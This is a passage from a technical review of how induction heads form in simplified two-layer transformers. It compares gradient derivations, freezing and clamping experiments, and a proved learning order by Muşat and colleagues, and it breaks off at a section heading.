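Once $W_K^2$ has learned its associations, the induction head attends more to keys with a larger share of the trigger's marker. In m a b k a, the largest share is at position 2, the position of a itself, as the table shows. The head would therefore attend to a more than to b and tend to predict a. Bietti and colleagues point out this error, which explains why predictions are still poor after two steps. Only the first layer can correct it, by concentrating the trigger's marker on the position directly after the trigger.

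To find the gradient of $W_K^1$, they replace the second layer's softmax with its linear approximation around zero, $a_t\approx\frac1T(1+u_t-\bar u)$. They also let the first layer choose where to attend from positions alone and copy only tokens. Let

$$M_s=(\Phi_1x_s)^\top W_K^2x_T$$

be the match between the query and the marker that position $s$ would supply. Moving first-layer attention at position $t$ towards position $s$ raises the second-layer score of $t$ in proportion to $M_s$, and this lowers the loss in proportion to the gain of $t$. At $W_K^1=0$, the four terms of the paper's Lemma 5 combine into

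$$-\nabla_{W_K^1}L=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_t(G_t-\bar G)\,\frac1t\sum_{s\le t}M_s\,(p_s-\bar p_{1:t})\,p_t^\top\Big],$$

where $\bar p_{1:t}$ is the average of the first $t$ position embeddings. The gain $G_t$ requires a trained output matrix, and the match $M_s$ requires a trained second-layer attention matrix. If either matrix is zero, so is the gradient.

Suppose both matrices hold their correct associations, with strengths $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$. Then $G_t-\bar G$ is large only if position $t$ holds the answer, and $M_s$ equals $\alpha'$ only if position $s$ holds the trigger. Let $t_q$ be the position of the first trigger. The answer always directly follows the trigger, so both conditions hold when $t_q=s=t-1$. Averaging over the data gives, for $s\le t$,

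$$p_s^\top W_K^1p_t\approx\frac{\eta\,\alpha\alpha'(T-1)}{T^2\,t}\Big\{\mathbb P(t_q=t-1)\Big(\mathbb 1\{s=t-1\}-\frac1t\Big)+O\Big(\frac1N\Big)\Big\}.$$

The model starts with no preference for the preceding position and develops one because triggers occur there in the data. The strength of this preference at position $t$ depends on how often a first trigger occurs at $t-1$. The gradient also has a factor of $1/t$, because uniform attention gives each position in a long context only a small share.

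The correct position still stands out clearly, although the error term again looks too large for the experiments. If the first trigger is equally likely to be anywhere in a context of 256, $\mathbb P(t_q=t-1)$ is about 0.004, whereas $1/N$ is about 0.015. But a wrong position $s$ contributes only when the trigger is at $s$, which also has probability of about 0.004. Its contribution then depends on how much likelier the answer is at position $t$ than elsewhere in the context. For uniform data, this difference is at most of order $1/N$ or $1/T$ in magnitude.

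### Why the dependence runs in one direction

All three matrices contribute to one path from the trigger to the prediction, so it may seem odd that one of them can learn without the others. The reason is that a softmax at zero still passes on an average. Let $\beta$ be the score that the first layer gives to the preceding position. For small scores, and leaving out the averages that each softmax subtracts, the path raises the score of an answer at position $t$ by about

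$$S=\frac{\alpha}{T}\Big[1+\frac{\alpha'}{t}(1+\beta)\Big].$$

Each 1 in this expression comes from uniform attention. The derivatives of $S$ show what each matrix depends on:

| Matrix | Strength | Derivative of $S$ | Derivative when all strengths are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | $\alpha$ | $\frac1T\big[1+\frac{\alpha'}{t}(1+\beta)\big]$ | $\frac1T$ |
| Second-layer attention matrix | $\alpha'$ | $\frac{\alpha}{Tt}(1+\beta)$ | 0 |
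| First-layer attention matrix | $\beta$ | $\frac{\alpha\alpha'}{Tt}$ | 0 |

The output matrix can use the second layer's uniform average, and the second-layer attention matrix, $W_K^2$, can use the first layer's uniform average. However, the output matrix transmits nothing while it is zero, and while $W_K^2$ is zero, the second layer's attention does not depend on what the first layer writes.

If all three matrices start at exactly zero and train together, this nesting determines the order in which they first receive a signal. The first gradient step changes only $W_O^2$, the second also changes $W_K^2$, and the third also changes $W_K^1$. In continuous time, the strengths of $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$ initially grow in proportion to $t$, $t^2$ and $t^4$, respectively. These rates hold only near the start, so they do not determine which matrix first reaches a useful strength. With random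 starting values, all three gradients are non-zero from the first step, so all three matrices start moving together, although the gradients of the attention matrices may point in a useless direction.

The proof by Kawata and colleagues contains a similar product. They require the step size for their merged value matrix to be at most of order 1. For the key-query matrix, they set a minimum only on the product of the two step sizes, of order $(N/N_{\mathrm{trg}})^3\log N$. Halving the value matrix's step size therefore doubles the minimum step size for the key-query matrix.

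### What the three-step theorem establishes

Bietti and colleagues combine the three results in Theorem 3, which they state informally. According to the theorem, training $W_O^2$, then $W_K^2$ and then $W_K^1$ with gradient steps on the population loss can build the induction circuit in a simplified setup. The appendix uses one step for each matrix.

The researchers impose this order, as in other proofs that train one matrix at a time. The theorem therefore shows that the top-down order suffices, not that joint training would follow it. Muşat and colleagues accordingly call the procedure a staged learning algorithm and prove an order for joint training separately. The derivatives above still show that training cannot start with an attention matrix when everything else is zero.

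The informal statement also mentions random initialization, while the derivation starts all three trainable matrices at zero. The difference matters when each matrix is updated only once, at $\eta=1$, because the random part of $W_O^2$ would still determine the sign of the next gradient.

The large steps that the paper proposes create another tension. They produce the large scores a finished induction head needs, but the third step relies on a linear approximation of the second layer's softmax that is accurate only for small scores. The conflict is mild at later positions because an untrained first layer dilutes the match. Setting $\alpha'=7.7$ is enough for 90 percent of the attention in a context of 256 once the markers are clean, but before $W_K^1$ learns, the score at position 128 is only 0.06. At position 10 the score is already 0.77, so the approximation is poor there.

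The simplified inputs also remove some complications by assumption. For instance, the output matrix's spurious associations have no effect in the derivation for $W_K^2$ because the values no longer contain markers, whereas an actual transformer computes queries, keys and values from the same residual stream. Bietti and colleagues also check the one-step solution numerically only for the output matrix, so only the approximate algebra supports the two attention steps.

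Later theory often takes the first layer as given. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites Bietti and colleagues, among others, for how a first layer learns to copy the preceding token, and trains only the second layer's key-query matrices. It sets the value and output matrices to suitable values in advance, so the key-query matrices receive a signal without any earlier learning stage. Kawata and colleagues also train no first layer and leave the coupled dynamics of two layers to future work.

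### The same three steps with relative positions

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, repeat the derivation with a different positional encoding. Bietti and colleagues use absolute positions, so $W_K^1$ must store a separate association for every position, such as 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. Wang and Sato add to each first-layer key a vector $r_{s-t}$ that encodes only the distance between the key's position and the query's. Queries and values contain only the token. The previous-token head can then work by linking every token, as a query, to the single vector $r_{-1}$.

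The first two steps hardly change. The output matrix gains the same associations of strength $\eta/(NT)$, including the spurious ones. The second-layer attention matrix has the same signal of order $1/T$ and the same error bound of order $T/N$, which Wang and Sato take from the earlier proof. Position vectors no longer enter the values, so the first layer does not copy them into the keys that $W_K^2$ acts on. Wang and Sato again assume that the matrices are trained from the top down, one step each, so their paper extends the staged argument to another architecture but does not test whether training would follow that order by itself.

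Their argument also does not fully establish that predictions remain uniform before the third step. They average the scores over random sequences and find the same average for every token. But in a single sequence, a token's score depends on how often it occurs in the context, so predictions are close to uniform only while $\alpha$ is small.

The encoding makes its main difference in the third step. With absolute positions, the score for attending from $t$ to $t-1$ is proportional to $\mathbb P(t_q=t-1)/t$. If the first trigger is equally likely to be anywhere, position 200 gets about a twentieth of the score of position 10. With relative positions, all positions contribute to the same association, so the score is proportional to

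$$\sum_{t}\frac{\mathbb P(t_q=t-1)}{t},$$

which is independent of where the head is in the sequence. The published formula omits a factor of $1/N$ that an earlier line of the proof contains, since a given token is the answer in only one sequence in $N$. With this factor restored, $N=65$ and $T=256$, the shared score is about as strong as the absolute encoding's score at position 13. Relative encoding is thus slightly weaker for the earliest positions and much stronger for late ones.

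Wang and Sato trained both versions on sequences of 256 tokens. With relative positions, $W_K^1$ stored over 90 percent of its target associations. With absolute positions, it failed to store most of those beyond position 128. This agrees with the $1/t$ dependence, although late first triggers are also rare in the data, which would have a similar effect.

In a second test, they trained on 128 tokens and evaluated on 256. With absolute encoding, the first layer's average attention to the preceding token fell from 0.55 over the first 128 positions to 0.20 over all 256. With relative encoding, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. The absolute positions past 128 never occurred in training, so this result is more about generalization to longer sequences than about the size of the gradient. But with relative encoding, the query is the token itself, so the previous-token head does not work for tokens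 that were absent from training.

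## Experiments that freeze, probe or clamp parts of the circuit

The derivations so far train one matrix at a time, in an order the researcher chooses. Experiments can check whether the matrices depend on each other in this way. Bietti and colleagues froze parts of their simplified transformer at random values and used the memory recall probe to see which other parts still learned. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, instead supplied parts of the circuit in finished form and measured how quickly the network learned the rest, a method they call clamping. The probe measures stored associations, freezing shows which matrix depends on which, and clamping measures how fast a part learns in isolation, but none of these methods measures gradient norms.

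### What the recall probe counts

Let $W_*=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M}v_ju_i^\top$ be the target memory of a matrix, where $\mathcal M$ is the set of pairs it should link. For the trained matrix $\hat W$, Bietti and colleagues define recall as

$$R(\hat W,W_*)=\frac1{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M}\mathbb 1\Big\{\arg\max_{j'}\,v_{j'}^\top\hat W u_i=j\Big\}.$$

With 65 characters and 256 positions, a random matrix scores about 1.5 percent on the two token memories, $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$, and about 0.4 percent on the position memory, $W_K^1$.

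Recall weights every pair equally, however rare it is in the data. Capital letters make up 26 of the 65 characters, so they determine 40 percent of the score of $W_K^2$ when any character can be a trigger. But they are seldom triggers, because Bietti and colleagues usually draw triggers in proportion to their frequency. A model can therefore predict nearly all trigger outputs correctly while its score on this probe is still well below 100 percent.

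For the attention matrices, the formula also differs from what attention does. In Bietti and colleagues' targets, $u_i$ is a key and $v_j$ a query, so the probe finds the query that best matches a given key, while the softmax compares keys for a given query. If a single key had high scores with every query, it would draw attention away from the right position without lowering recall. Wang and Sato fix the query when they apply the probe to $W_K^1$, which is closer to what the head computes.

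### Freezing matrices for 300 iterations

In their main freezing experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward matrix and trained only on the outputs that follow a trigger's second or later occurrence, all of which a working induction circuit can predict. Each sequence had five random triggers with uniformly random outputs, and the embeddings had 128 dimensions. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, using a step size of 0.2, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of $10^{-4}$ and 512 new sequences of 256 tokens per iteration. They froze some of the three matrices until iteration 300, after about 39 million tokens, and then trained all three.

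Training the attention matrices led to no learning while the output matrix was frozen. When both attention matrices were frozen, the output matrix still learned its correct associations, but the model's predictions stayed poor. The derivations predict these results.

The attention matrices still received gradients in these runs because the frozen output matrix was random, not zero. A plot of gradient norms would therefore have shown nonzero values for two matrices that were learning nothing useful.

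Two further runs each trained one attention matrix with the other frozen. $W_K^2$ learned more easily than $W_K^1$, probably because even an untrained first layer writes a faint marker for $W_K^2$ to match. Training the two together worked better still, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that feedback between them helps. Clearer markers from the first layer strengthen the signal for $W_K^2$, and better matching in turn strengthens the signal for $W_K^1$. The evidence for the order of the two attention matrices is therefore that one learned more easily than the other, whereas nothing happened without the output matrix.

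Within $W_K^1$, the associations for the first 64 positions formed much faster than those for later ones. Bietti and colleagues point out that the previous-token head only needs to mark the first occurrence of each trigger, which usually comes early. If characters were drawn independently, a character with a frequency of 5 percent would first appear after position 64 in only 4 percent of sequences, compared with 53 percent for a character with a frequency of 1 percent. Late positions therefore get their signal mostly from rare triggers. The pattern also depends on the positional encoding, because Wang and Sato's relative encoding stores one shared association for all positions.

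### Which weights could have taken over

The claim that nothing learns without the output matrix holds for a model in which the embeddings and value matrices are also frozen. By contrast, in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key matrices of a Llama-style transformer at random values and trained everything else, including the embeddings, the value matrices and the feed-forward layers.

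This model still learned two tasks that call for induction. In one, it retrieved the value paired with a queried key from up to 30 pairs. In the other, k-hop, it repeated the induction step several times, each time looking up the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one.

| Model | Retrieval accuracy | k-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 100% | 99.99% |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 97.01% | 96.73% |
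| Attention pattern itself random and fixed | 11.24% | 48.58% |

In a two-layer example, Dong and colleagues found the usual pair of heads, one attending to the previous token and the other to the right answer. Attention scores depend on both the query and key matrices and the vectors that enter them, so if training can change those vectors, it can produce the right scores through a fixed random matrix. The circuit fails to form only when the attention pattern cannot respond to the input, as in the last row.

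An attention matrix therefore needs to learn only if no other weights can perform its function. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, no other weights can, which makes the result easy to interpret but limits how far it applies to ordinary transformers. However, training fewer weights does not necessarily distort the dynamics. Muşat and colleagues found that induction heads emerged just as well, and slightly faster, when they trained only three of their model's parameters.

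### Adding the feed-forward matrix

In ordinary training nothing is frozen on purpose, and the model has to predict every token. Bietti and colleagues came closer to this in a second set of runs, which included the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ and trained all four matrices together on all tokens. To follow $W_F$, they measured how far its predictions were from the global bigram distribution $\pi_b$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree:

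$$d_{KL}(W_F,\pi_b)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}d_{KL}\big(\sigma(W_UW_Fw_E(k)),\,\pi_b(\cdot\mid k)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the softmax and $W_U$ contains the output embeddings of all tokens. With three random triggers and a step size of 1, this divergence fell quickly in the first iterations, along with the overall loss. Recall in the output matrix also rose early but improved the trigger predictions only slightly. The full mechanism took longer to form, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to the attention matrices learning more slowly.

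The first matrix to learn was outside the induction circuit. $W_F$ has an advantage because it receives the current token directly, while the attention output at this stage averages over many irrelevant tokens. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer model learning a fixed generic answer. To predict that answer reliably after one gradient step, the feed-forward matrix needs a number of sequences that grows at most logarithmically with vocabulary size, while the value matrix needs a number roughly proportional to vocabulary size.

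Later in training, $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ began to compete and their probe results got slightly worse, though the circuit itself may not have deteriorated. The feed-forward matrix $W_F$ receives the induction head's output and adds its own transformation of it, so the complete map from a retrieved token to a prediction is $(I+W_F)W_O^2W_V^2$. The probe tests only $W_O^2W_V^2$. If $W_F$ starts to amplify or suppress copied tokens, the best $W_O^2$ is no longer the one the probe tests for. Bietti and colleagues suspect that $W_F$ uses the induction head's output to select between the copied token and the global bigram, a choice that differs from sequence to sequence when triggers are random.

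Training the whole model, with trainable embeddings, layer normalisation and a nonlinear feed-forward layer, produced loss, accuracy and recall curves much like those of the simplified version.

### How the triggers and outputs change the pace

Bietti and colleagues also varied the data to see which matrix limited the circuit. The settings they compared included one fixed trigger (the most common character) and five fixed triggers (the sixth to tenth most common).

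| Change to the data | What lagged | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers | $W_O^2$ | fewer trigger outputs to learn from |
| Rarer fixed triggers | $W_O^2$ | fewer trigger outputs to learn from |
| Random instead of fixed triggers | the attention matrices | many more triggers for $W_K^2$ to store |
| Outputs drawn from global bigrams instead of uniformly | $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ | less variety, and $W_F$ already predicts many outputs |

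The first three changes slowed the learning of trigger outputs. Fewer or rarer triggers delay learning of the matrix that the other two depend on, so they should delay the whole sequence. Random triggers instead lengthen the time between when the output matrix works and when the whole circuit works.

The probe of $W_K^2$ somewhat favors fixed triggers over random ones. With fixed triggers, it tests only those triggers, so its value with a single trigger can only be 0 or 100 percent. With random triggers, the matrix must store associations for the entire vocabulary to score 100 percent. The in-context loss does not have this problem, and it also fell more slowly with random triggers.

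Models trained on outputs drawn from global bigrams were less accurate on outputs that were unusual after their trigger, whereas models trained on uniform outputs did well on both usual and unusual ones. Recall in $W_K^1$ was about the same either way, since a previous-token head is useful at every position whatever the outputs are.

The strengths of the stored associations after training follow the same logic. In a model trained with three random triggers and uniform outputs, the associations in $W_O^2$ were about equally strong. Those in $W_K^2$ varied, apparently with how often each character was a trigger, and those in $W_K^1$ were weaker at late positions.

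### Supplying finished parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues asked how quickly the rest of the circuit forms if one part works perfectly from the start, whereas freezing a matrix at random values shows what happens without it. Their sequences were much shorter than those of Bietti and colleagues. Each contained two images, each followed by its label, and then a repeat of one of the images, as in A 0 B 1 A, where the correct answer is 0. The images were handwritten characters from 50 classes. There were five possible labels, and their pairing with images changed between sequences. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, no feed-forward layers, and separately trained query, key, value and output matrices.

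They divided the work of the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position.
3. The induction head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the attended label to the output.

Singh and colleagues supplied part of the circuit by replacing activations throughout training, while gradients still flowed to everything else. They could not just insert trained weights, because both layers must use the same directions of the residual stream for the same information. When they fixed the first layer at weights from a trained model, the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random values.

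The clamp on the matching computations set the induction head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The clamp on output copying used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's scores for those labels. The clamp on the first layer gave the second layer clean copies of the previous tokens to match on. These tests kept only one second-layer head active, the one that learned fastest by itself.

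| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | everything else | similar to the run with nothing supplied |
| The whole first layer | matching and output copying | sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Output copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
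| First layer and output copying | matching | closer to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | output copying | smooth exponential, no plateau |

(The paper calls the unit iterations, although its appendix indicates that the time axis counts sequences, of which each training step uses 32.)

Singh and colleagues conclude from these curves that three interacting subcircuits produce the sudden drop: the first layer, the matching in the second layer, and output copying. Earlier work concentrated on the first two and often treated copying as the easy part.

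The three subcircuits correspond only roughly to $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$. The first-layer subcircuit includes copying the previous token, which frozen random matrices do in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues. Output copying involved the first layer as well as the second. When Singh and colleagues removed the five first-layer heads that did not attend to the previous token, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns intact, accuracy fell to 34 percent, evidently because those heads helped prepare the labels for copying.

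### Fast in isolation, first in training

Output copying had the smoothest learning curve when the rest of the circuit was supplied. This agrees with the top-down order in one respect, since copying has no hidden step that depends on another being learned first. But clamping cannot establish the order, because a part that learns quickly when the others already work may still learn late in ordinary training, when the others must be learned first. The first-layer attention matrix could be an example, because its gradient becomes very strong once the other two matrices work.

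Singh and colleagues did not test that case. None of their runs supplies both matching and output copying and leaves only the first layer to learn, so they have no isolated learning speed for the first layer to compare with the other two. Those two speeds also vary with the data. Adding image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels greatly slowed copying but not matching. Bietti and colleagues saw a similar split when they gave the attention matrices more triggers to store or the output matrix fewer examples to learn from. A ranking by isolated speed therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the circuit.

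The run that supplied only attention to the previous token is the most direct test of $W_K^1$, and it hardly changed the loss curve, probably because the sequences were short. In A 0 B 1 A, uniform first-layer attention gives the first A a weight of 1/2 at the label 0 and 1/4 at the label 1. The weights for B are 0 and 1/4. The correct label has the larger weight in both cases, so the induction head can tell the labels apart before the first layer has learned to attend to the previous token. In a context of 256 tokens, these differences are far smaller. Clamping all eight first-layer heads to the previous token slowed learning severely, presumably because no head was left to help with copying.

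The run with nothing supplied gives better evidence for the order. Before the sudden drop, the model stayed for some time at 50 percent accuracy, whereas guessing among all five labels would give 20 percent. It had learned to give about equal probability to the two labels in the context, but not to choose between them. A model can do this by copying with roughly uniform attention and no matching, as the top-down order predicts for the early phase. However, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output at this stage, so some of the early copying may have bypassed the induction head.

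Singh and colleagues also tracked copying in ordinary training by making the induction head's attention perfect at each saved checkpoint and measuring the loss. By this measure, copying was learned earlier than the computations that remain to be learned when only attention to the previous token is made perfect. Those computations include output copying, so they could hardly have all been learned before it.

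Singh and colleagues illustrate why the loss stays flat for so long with a toy model of three vectors whose products $a_ib_jc_k$ must match fixed targets. The gradient of each vector is proportional to the product of the other two, so all three learn slowly when they start near zero. Suppose each vector is a single number $x$ that starts at $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the target product is 1. While the numbers are small and equal, each grows at a rate of about $x^2$, and learning takes roughly $1/\varepsilon=100$ units of time. If one of them is already at its final value of 1, the other two grow at a rate of about $x$, and learning takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)=4.6$ units. If two are, the third approaches its target exponentially from the start.

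The toy model accounts for the plateau, but it treats its three parts identically, so it cannot predict the order in which they are learned. The induction circuit is not symmetric in this way, because uniform attention gives the output matrix a gradient signal even while both attention matrices are zero. The network does learn to copy faster when attention is better. Singh and colleagues clamped one induction head to an imperfect attention pattern, and as the pattern favoured the correct label less, the loss curve gradually changed from a smooth exponential to a plateau followed by a drop. When they fixed attention entirely on the wrong label, the loss fell smoothly again, because the network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. The direction of attention can therefore determine the sign of what the output weights learn.

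*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) gives a more extreme example of how little remains to be learned once attention works. It studies a related in-context task that a network learns in several phases, each with its own circuit. When the final circuit was in place from the start, the network reached 100 percent accuracy in a single step.

The order in which parts of the circuit stop changing is a separate question. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on 12,800 image classes with fixed labels. The model first used an induction circuit and later switched to recalling which of the labels in the context belonged to the image. The researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, and every checkpoint after the initial plateau behaved almost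 as before. The second layer had essentially settled by then, while first-layer heads later switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The first layer therefore stopped changing last, but only because its function changed after the induction circuit had formed.

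## Training all matrices at once: a proved order and its time scales

Freezing and clamping both interfere with training, so neither can show which matrix learns first without intervention. Muşat and colleagues prove an order for a simplified two-layer transformer in which each of the three matrices has one trainable number, and all three numbers start at zero and train together. The output matrix reaches the threshold first, then the second-layer attention matrix, then the first-layer attention matrix. The proof also gives the time each matrix takes as a function of context length.

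### From three matrices to three numbers

Muşat and colleagues use sequences of $N$ item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one of the items. The model must output that item's label. For $N=2$, the correct output for the sequence $a_1\,b_1\,a_2\,b_2\,a_1$ is $b_1$. Items and labels are random vectors that change with every sequence, so the model cannot memorise any pair. Each item also carries a random position vector $p_i$, and its label carries $Mp_i$, where the fixed matrix $M$ swaps the two halves of a vector. The model can match an item to its label only through this relation between their position vectors.

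Each head appends its output to the residual stream as new coordinates instead of adding it, so the vector at each position grows from $2D$ numbers to $4D$ and then $8D$, and different kinds of information never overlap. There are no value matrices, because each head copies whole vectors. The trained parameters are one merged key-query matrix per layer and an output matrix, $28D^2$ parameters in all, and the loss is the squared distance between the model's output and the correct label. Since the correct label is the same vector as the label in the context, the output matrix needs only one number, the strength of the copy.

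When training starts from zero and follows the population gradient, the $28D^2$ parameters stay in a subspace of only 19 dimensions: 3 for the first-layer attention matrix, 12 for the second-layer one and 4 for the output matrix. The proof uses symmetry. Applying any rotation or reflection $E$ to all items and labels produces equally likely sequences, so the average gradient stays the same. But the transformation also turns any $D\times D$ block $G$ of the gradient that links contents to contents into $E^\top GE$, so $G=E^\top GE$ for every $E$. Choosing an $E$ that flips the sign of one coordinate shows that the off-diagonal entries of $G$ are zero, and choosing one that swaps two coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are equal, so $G$ is a multiple of the identity. By similar arguments, the blocks for positions can contain multiples of the identity and of $M$, and the blocks linking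 contents and positions are zero. Weights that start at zero have this form, and every training step preserves it.

Only three of the 19 numbers become large during training:

- $\gamma$, in the output matrix, scales the copy of whatever the second head retrieved.
- $\beta$, in the second-layer attention matrix, determines how strongly the query matches the item that the first head wrote at a position.
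- $\alpha$, in the first-layer attention matrix, determines how strongly each label attends to its own item.

These three numbers correspond to those in Reddy's earlier model (*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, 2023), which parameterised the attention scores directly instead of deriving them from weight matrices. Musat and colleagues' 2026 extension keeps all three and adds a fourth for memorised answers.

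### The first move with ten pairs

Let $N=10$, let all the vectors be orthogonal with length 1, and let the query repeat the item of the last pair. The sequence then has 21 positions. At the start $\alpha=\beta=\gamma=0$, so both heads attend uniformly. The last position averages over all 21 tokens, which include the queried item twice and every other item and label once. The output is

$$z=\frac{\gamma}{21}\Big(2a_{10}+\sum_{i=1}^{9}a_i+\sum_{i=1}^{10}b_i\Big),$$

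and the loss is

$$L=\|b_{10}-z\|^2=1-\frac{2}{21}\gamma+\frac{23}{441}\gamma^2 .$$

At $\gamma=0$, the gradient pushes $\gamma$ up at a rate of $2/21$ (about 0.095). If attention stays uniform, $\gamma$ settles at $21/23$ (about 0.91), where the loss is $22/23$. The output matrix has then completed its first phase of growth, but the loss has fallen by only 4 percent, so the loss curve looks like the start of a plateau.

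The gradient on $\beta$ is zero as long as $\gamma=0$. Once $\gamma$ has settled, $\beta$ can use the traces of the queried item that the first head's uniform averages leave behind. The item makes up $1/19$ of the average at its own position, $1/20$ at its label and $2/21$ at the query. More attention to the label lowers the loss, while more attention to the other two positions raises it. Together these effects give

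$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}=\frac{2}{23}\Big[\frac{22}{23}\cdot\frac1{20}-\frac{2}{23}\Big(\frac1{19}+\frac2{21}\Big)\Big]\approx 0.003,$$

which is about a thirtieth of the first gradient on $\gamma$. The gradient on $\alpha$ is exactly zero while $\beta=0$.

### The theorem and its gradient bounds

For the proof, Muşat and colleagues also stop each position from attending to itself, which is unusual but simplifies the algebra. This changes the ten-pair figures slightly. The first gradient on $\gamma$ becomes $1/10$, $\gamma$ settles at 1, the loss falls to $19/20$, and the gradient on $\beta$ is then 0.005.

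Let $\pi=e^\alpha/(e^\alpha+2N-2)$ be the share of its attention that the last label gives to its own item in the first layer. Let $s=e^{\beta\pi}$ and $r=s+2N-1$, so that the query gives the correct label a share $s/r$ of its attention. Training with infinitely small steps then follows three equations:

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}=\frac{2s}{r}-2\gamma\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{r^2},$$

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{2(2N-1)\,s\,\pi\,\gamma}{r^2}\Big(1-\gamma\,\frac{s-1}{r}\Big),\qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\beta\,(1-\pi)\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

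The theorem concerns the times at which the three numbers first reach 1/2. It says that $T_\gamma<T_\beta<T_\alpha$, with

$$T_\gamma=\Theta(N),\qquad T_\beta=\Theta(N^2),\qquad T_\alpha=\Theta(N^2),$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means between two constant multiples of $N^2$ once $N$ is large.

The correct label makes up $1/(2N)$ of a uniform average, so the gradient on $\gamma$ stays between about $1/(2N)$ and $1/N$ until $\gamma$ reaches 1/2. Reaching 1/2 therefore takes time proportional to $N$.

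$\beta$ grows slowly for two reasons. The untrained first head puts only about $1/(2N)$ of the queried item at its label, so a change in $\beta$ barely changes the label's attention score. A change in that score then changes the label's attention by only about $1/(2N)$ times as much, because the label starts with such a small share. The gradient on $\beta$ is therefore of order $1/N^2$, even after $\gamma$ has grown. While $\gamma$ is still growing, $\beta$ can reach a value of order $1/N$ at most.

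The gradient on $\alpha$ equals the gradient on $\beta$ multiplied by $\beta(1-\pi)$. This factor is less than one while $\beta$ is below 1/2, so $\alpha$ can't overtake $\beta$ before then. After that, the gradient on $\alpha$ exceeds roughly $1/(8N^2)$, and $\alpha$ needs at most about $4N^2$ more units of time to reach 1/2. (This bound comes from the detailed proof. The sketch in the main text gives a smaller order for the gradient, which would not fit the stated time.)

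So $\alpha$ finishes last by the theorem's threshold, but the time it needs is of the same order as $\beta$'s. The wide gap in time is between the output matrix and the two attention matrices.

### What happens after the threshold

The last of the three equations has an exact solution. Starting from zero, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ always satisfy

$$\alpha+\frac{e^\alpha-1}{2N-2}=\frac{\beta^2}{2}.$$

For large $N$ this is roughly $\alpha=\beta^2/2$, so $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 when $\beta$ is about 1. Substituting this into the equation for $\beta$, with $\gamma$ and $s$ still close to 1, gives $d\beta/dt\approx e^{\beta^2/2}/(2N^2)$. With the constants hidden in the theorem made explicit, $T_\gamma$ is then about $0.69N$, $T_\beta$ about $0.96N^2$ and $T_\alpha$ about $1.7N^2$. Growth keeps accelerating, and the circuit is essentially complete at about $2.5N^2$.

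Solving the equations numerically for $N=10$ gives this course of training:

| Time | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Gradient on $\gamma$ | Gradient on $\beta$ | Gradient on $\alpha$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.00002 | 0.96 |
| 104 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| 180 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.94 |
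| 239 | 1.42 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 246 | 1.92 | 3.04 | 3.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

(The gradients are the rates at which training raises each number.)

At time 180 all three numbers have reached 1/2, which Muşat and colleagues define as the emergence of an induction head. But the query gives the correct label only 5.4 percent of its attention, compared with 5 percent under uniform attention, and the loss has hardly changed. About 60 units later, the loss falls from 0.85 to below 0.1 within about ten units of time. The sequence that the theorem establishes therefore occurs almost entirely while the loss is on its plateau.

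The gradient on $\alpha$ peaks at about 0.32 during the drop, roughly three times the initial gradient on $\gamma$ and more than sixty times the initial gradient on $\beta$. Although $\alpha$ emerges last, it receives the largest gradient of the three because $\beta$ is already large by then and each gain in $\alpha$ makes the next one easier. The output matrix also receives its largest gradient at this stage, 0.14 compared with 0.10 at the start. All three gradients peak within a few units of each other, so the order of the peaks is uninformative here.

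The order of the last two also depends on the threshold. With ten pairs, $\alpha$ overtakes $\beta$ when both are about 2.5, and it reaches 3 while $\beta$ is still at 2.85, so a threshold of 3 would put the first-layer attention matrix before the second-layer one. For very large $N$, the crossing moves down to about 2. A low threshold widens the second-layer matrix's lead. At large $N$, $\alpha$ takes about 1.8 times as long as $\beta$ to reach 1/2, but more than four times as long to reach 0.1. Muşat and colleagues use 0.1 instead of 1/2 for the two attention numbers in their plot of emergence times to make the gap easier to see.

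### The assumptions and the empirical checks

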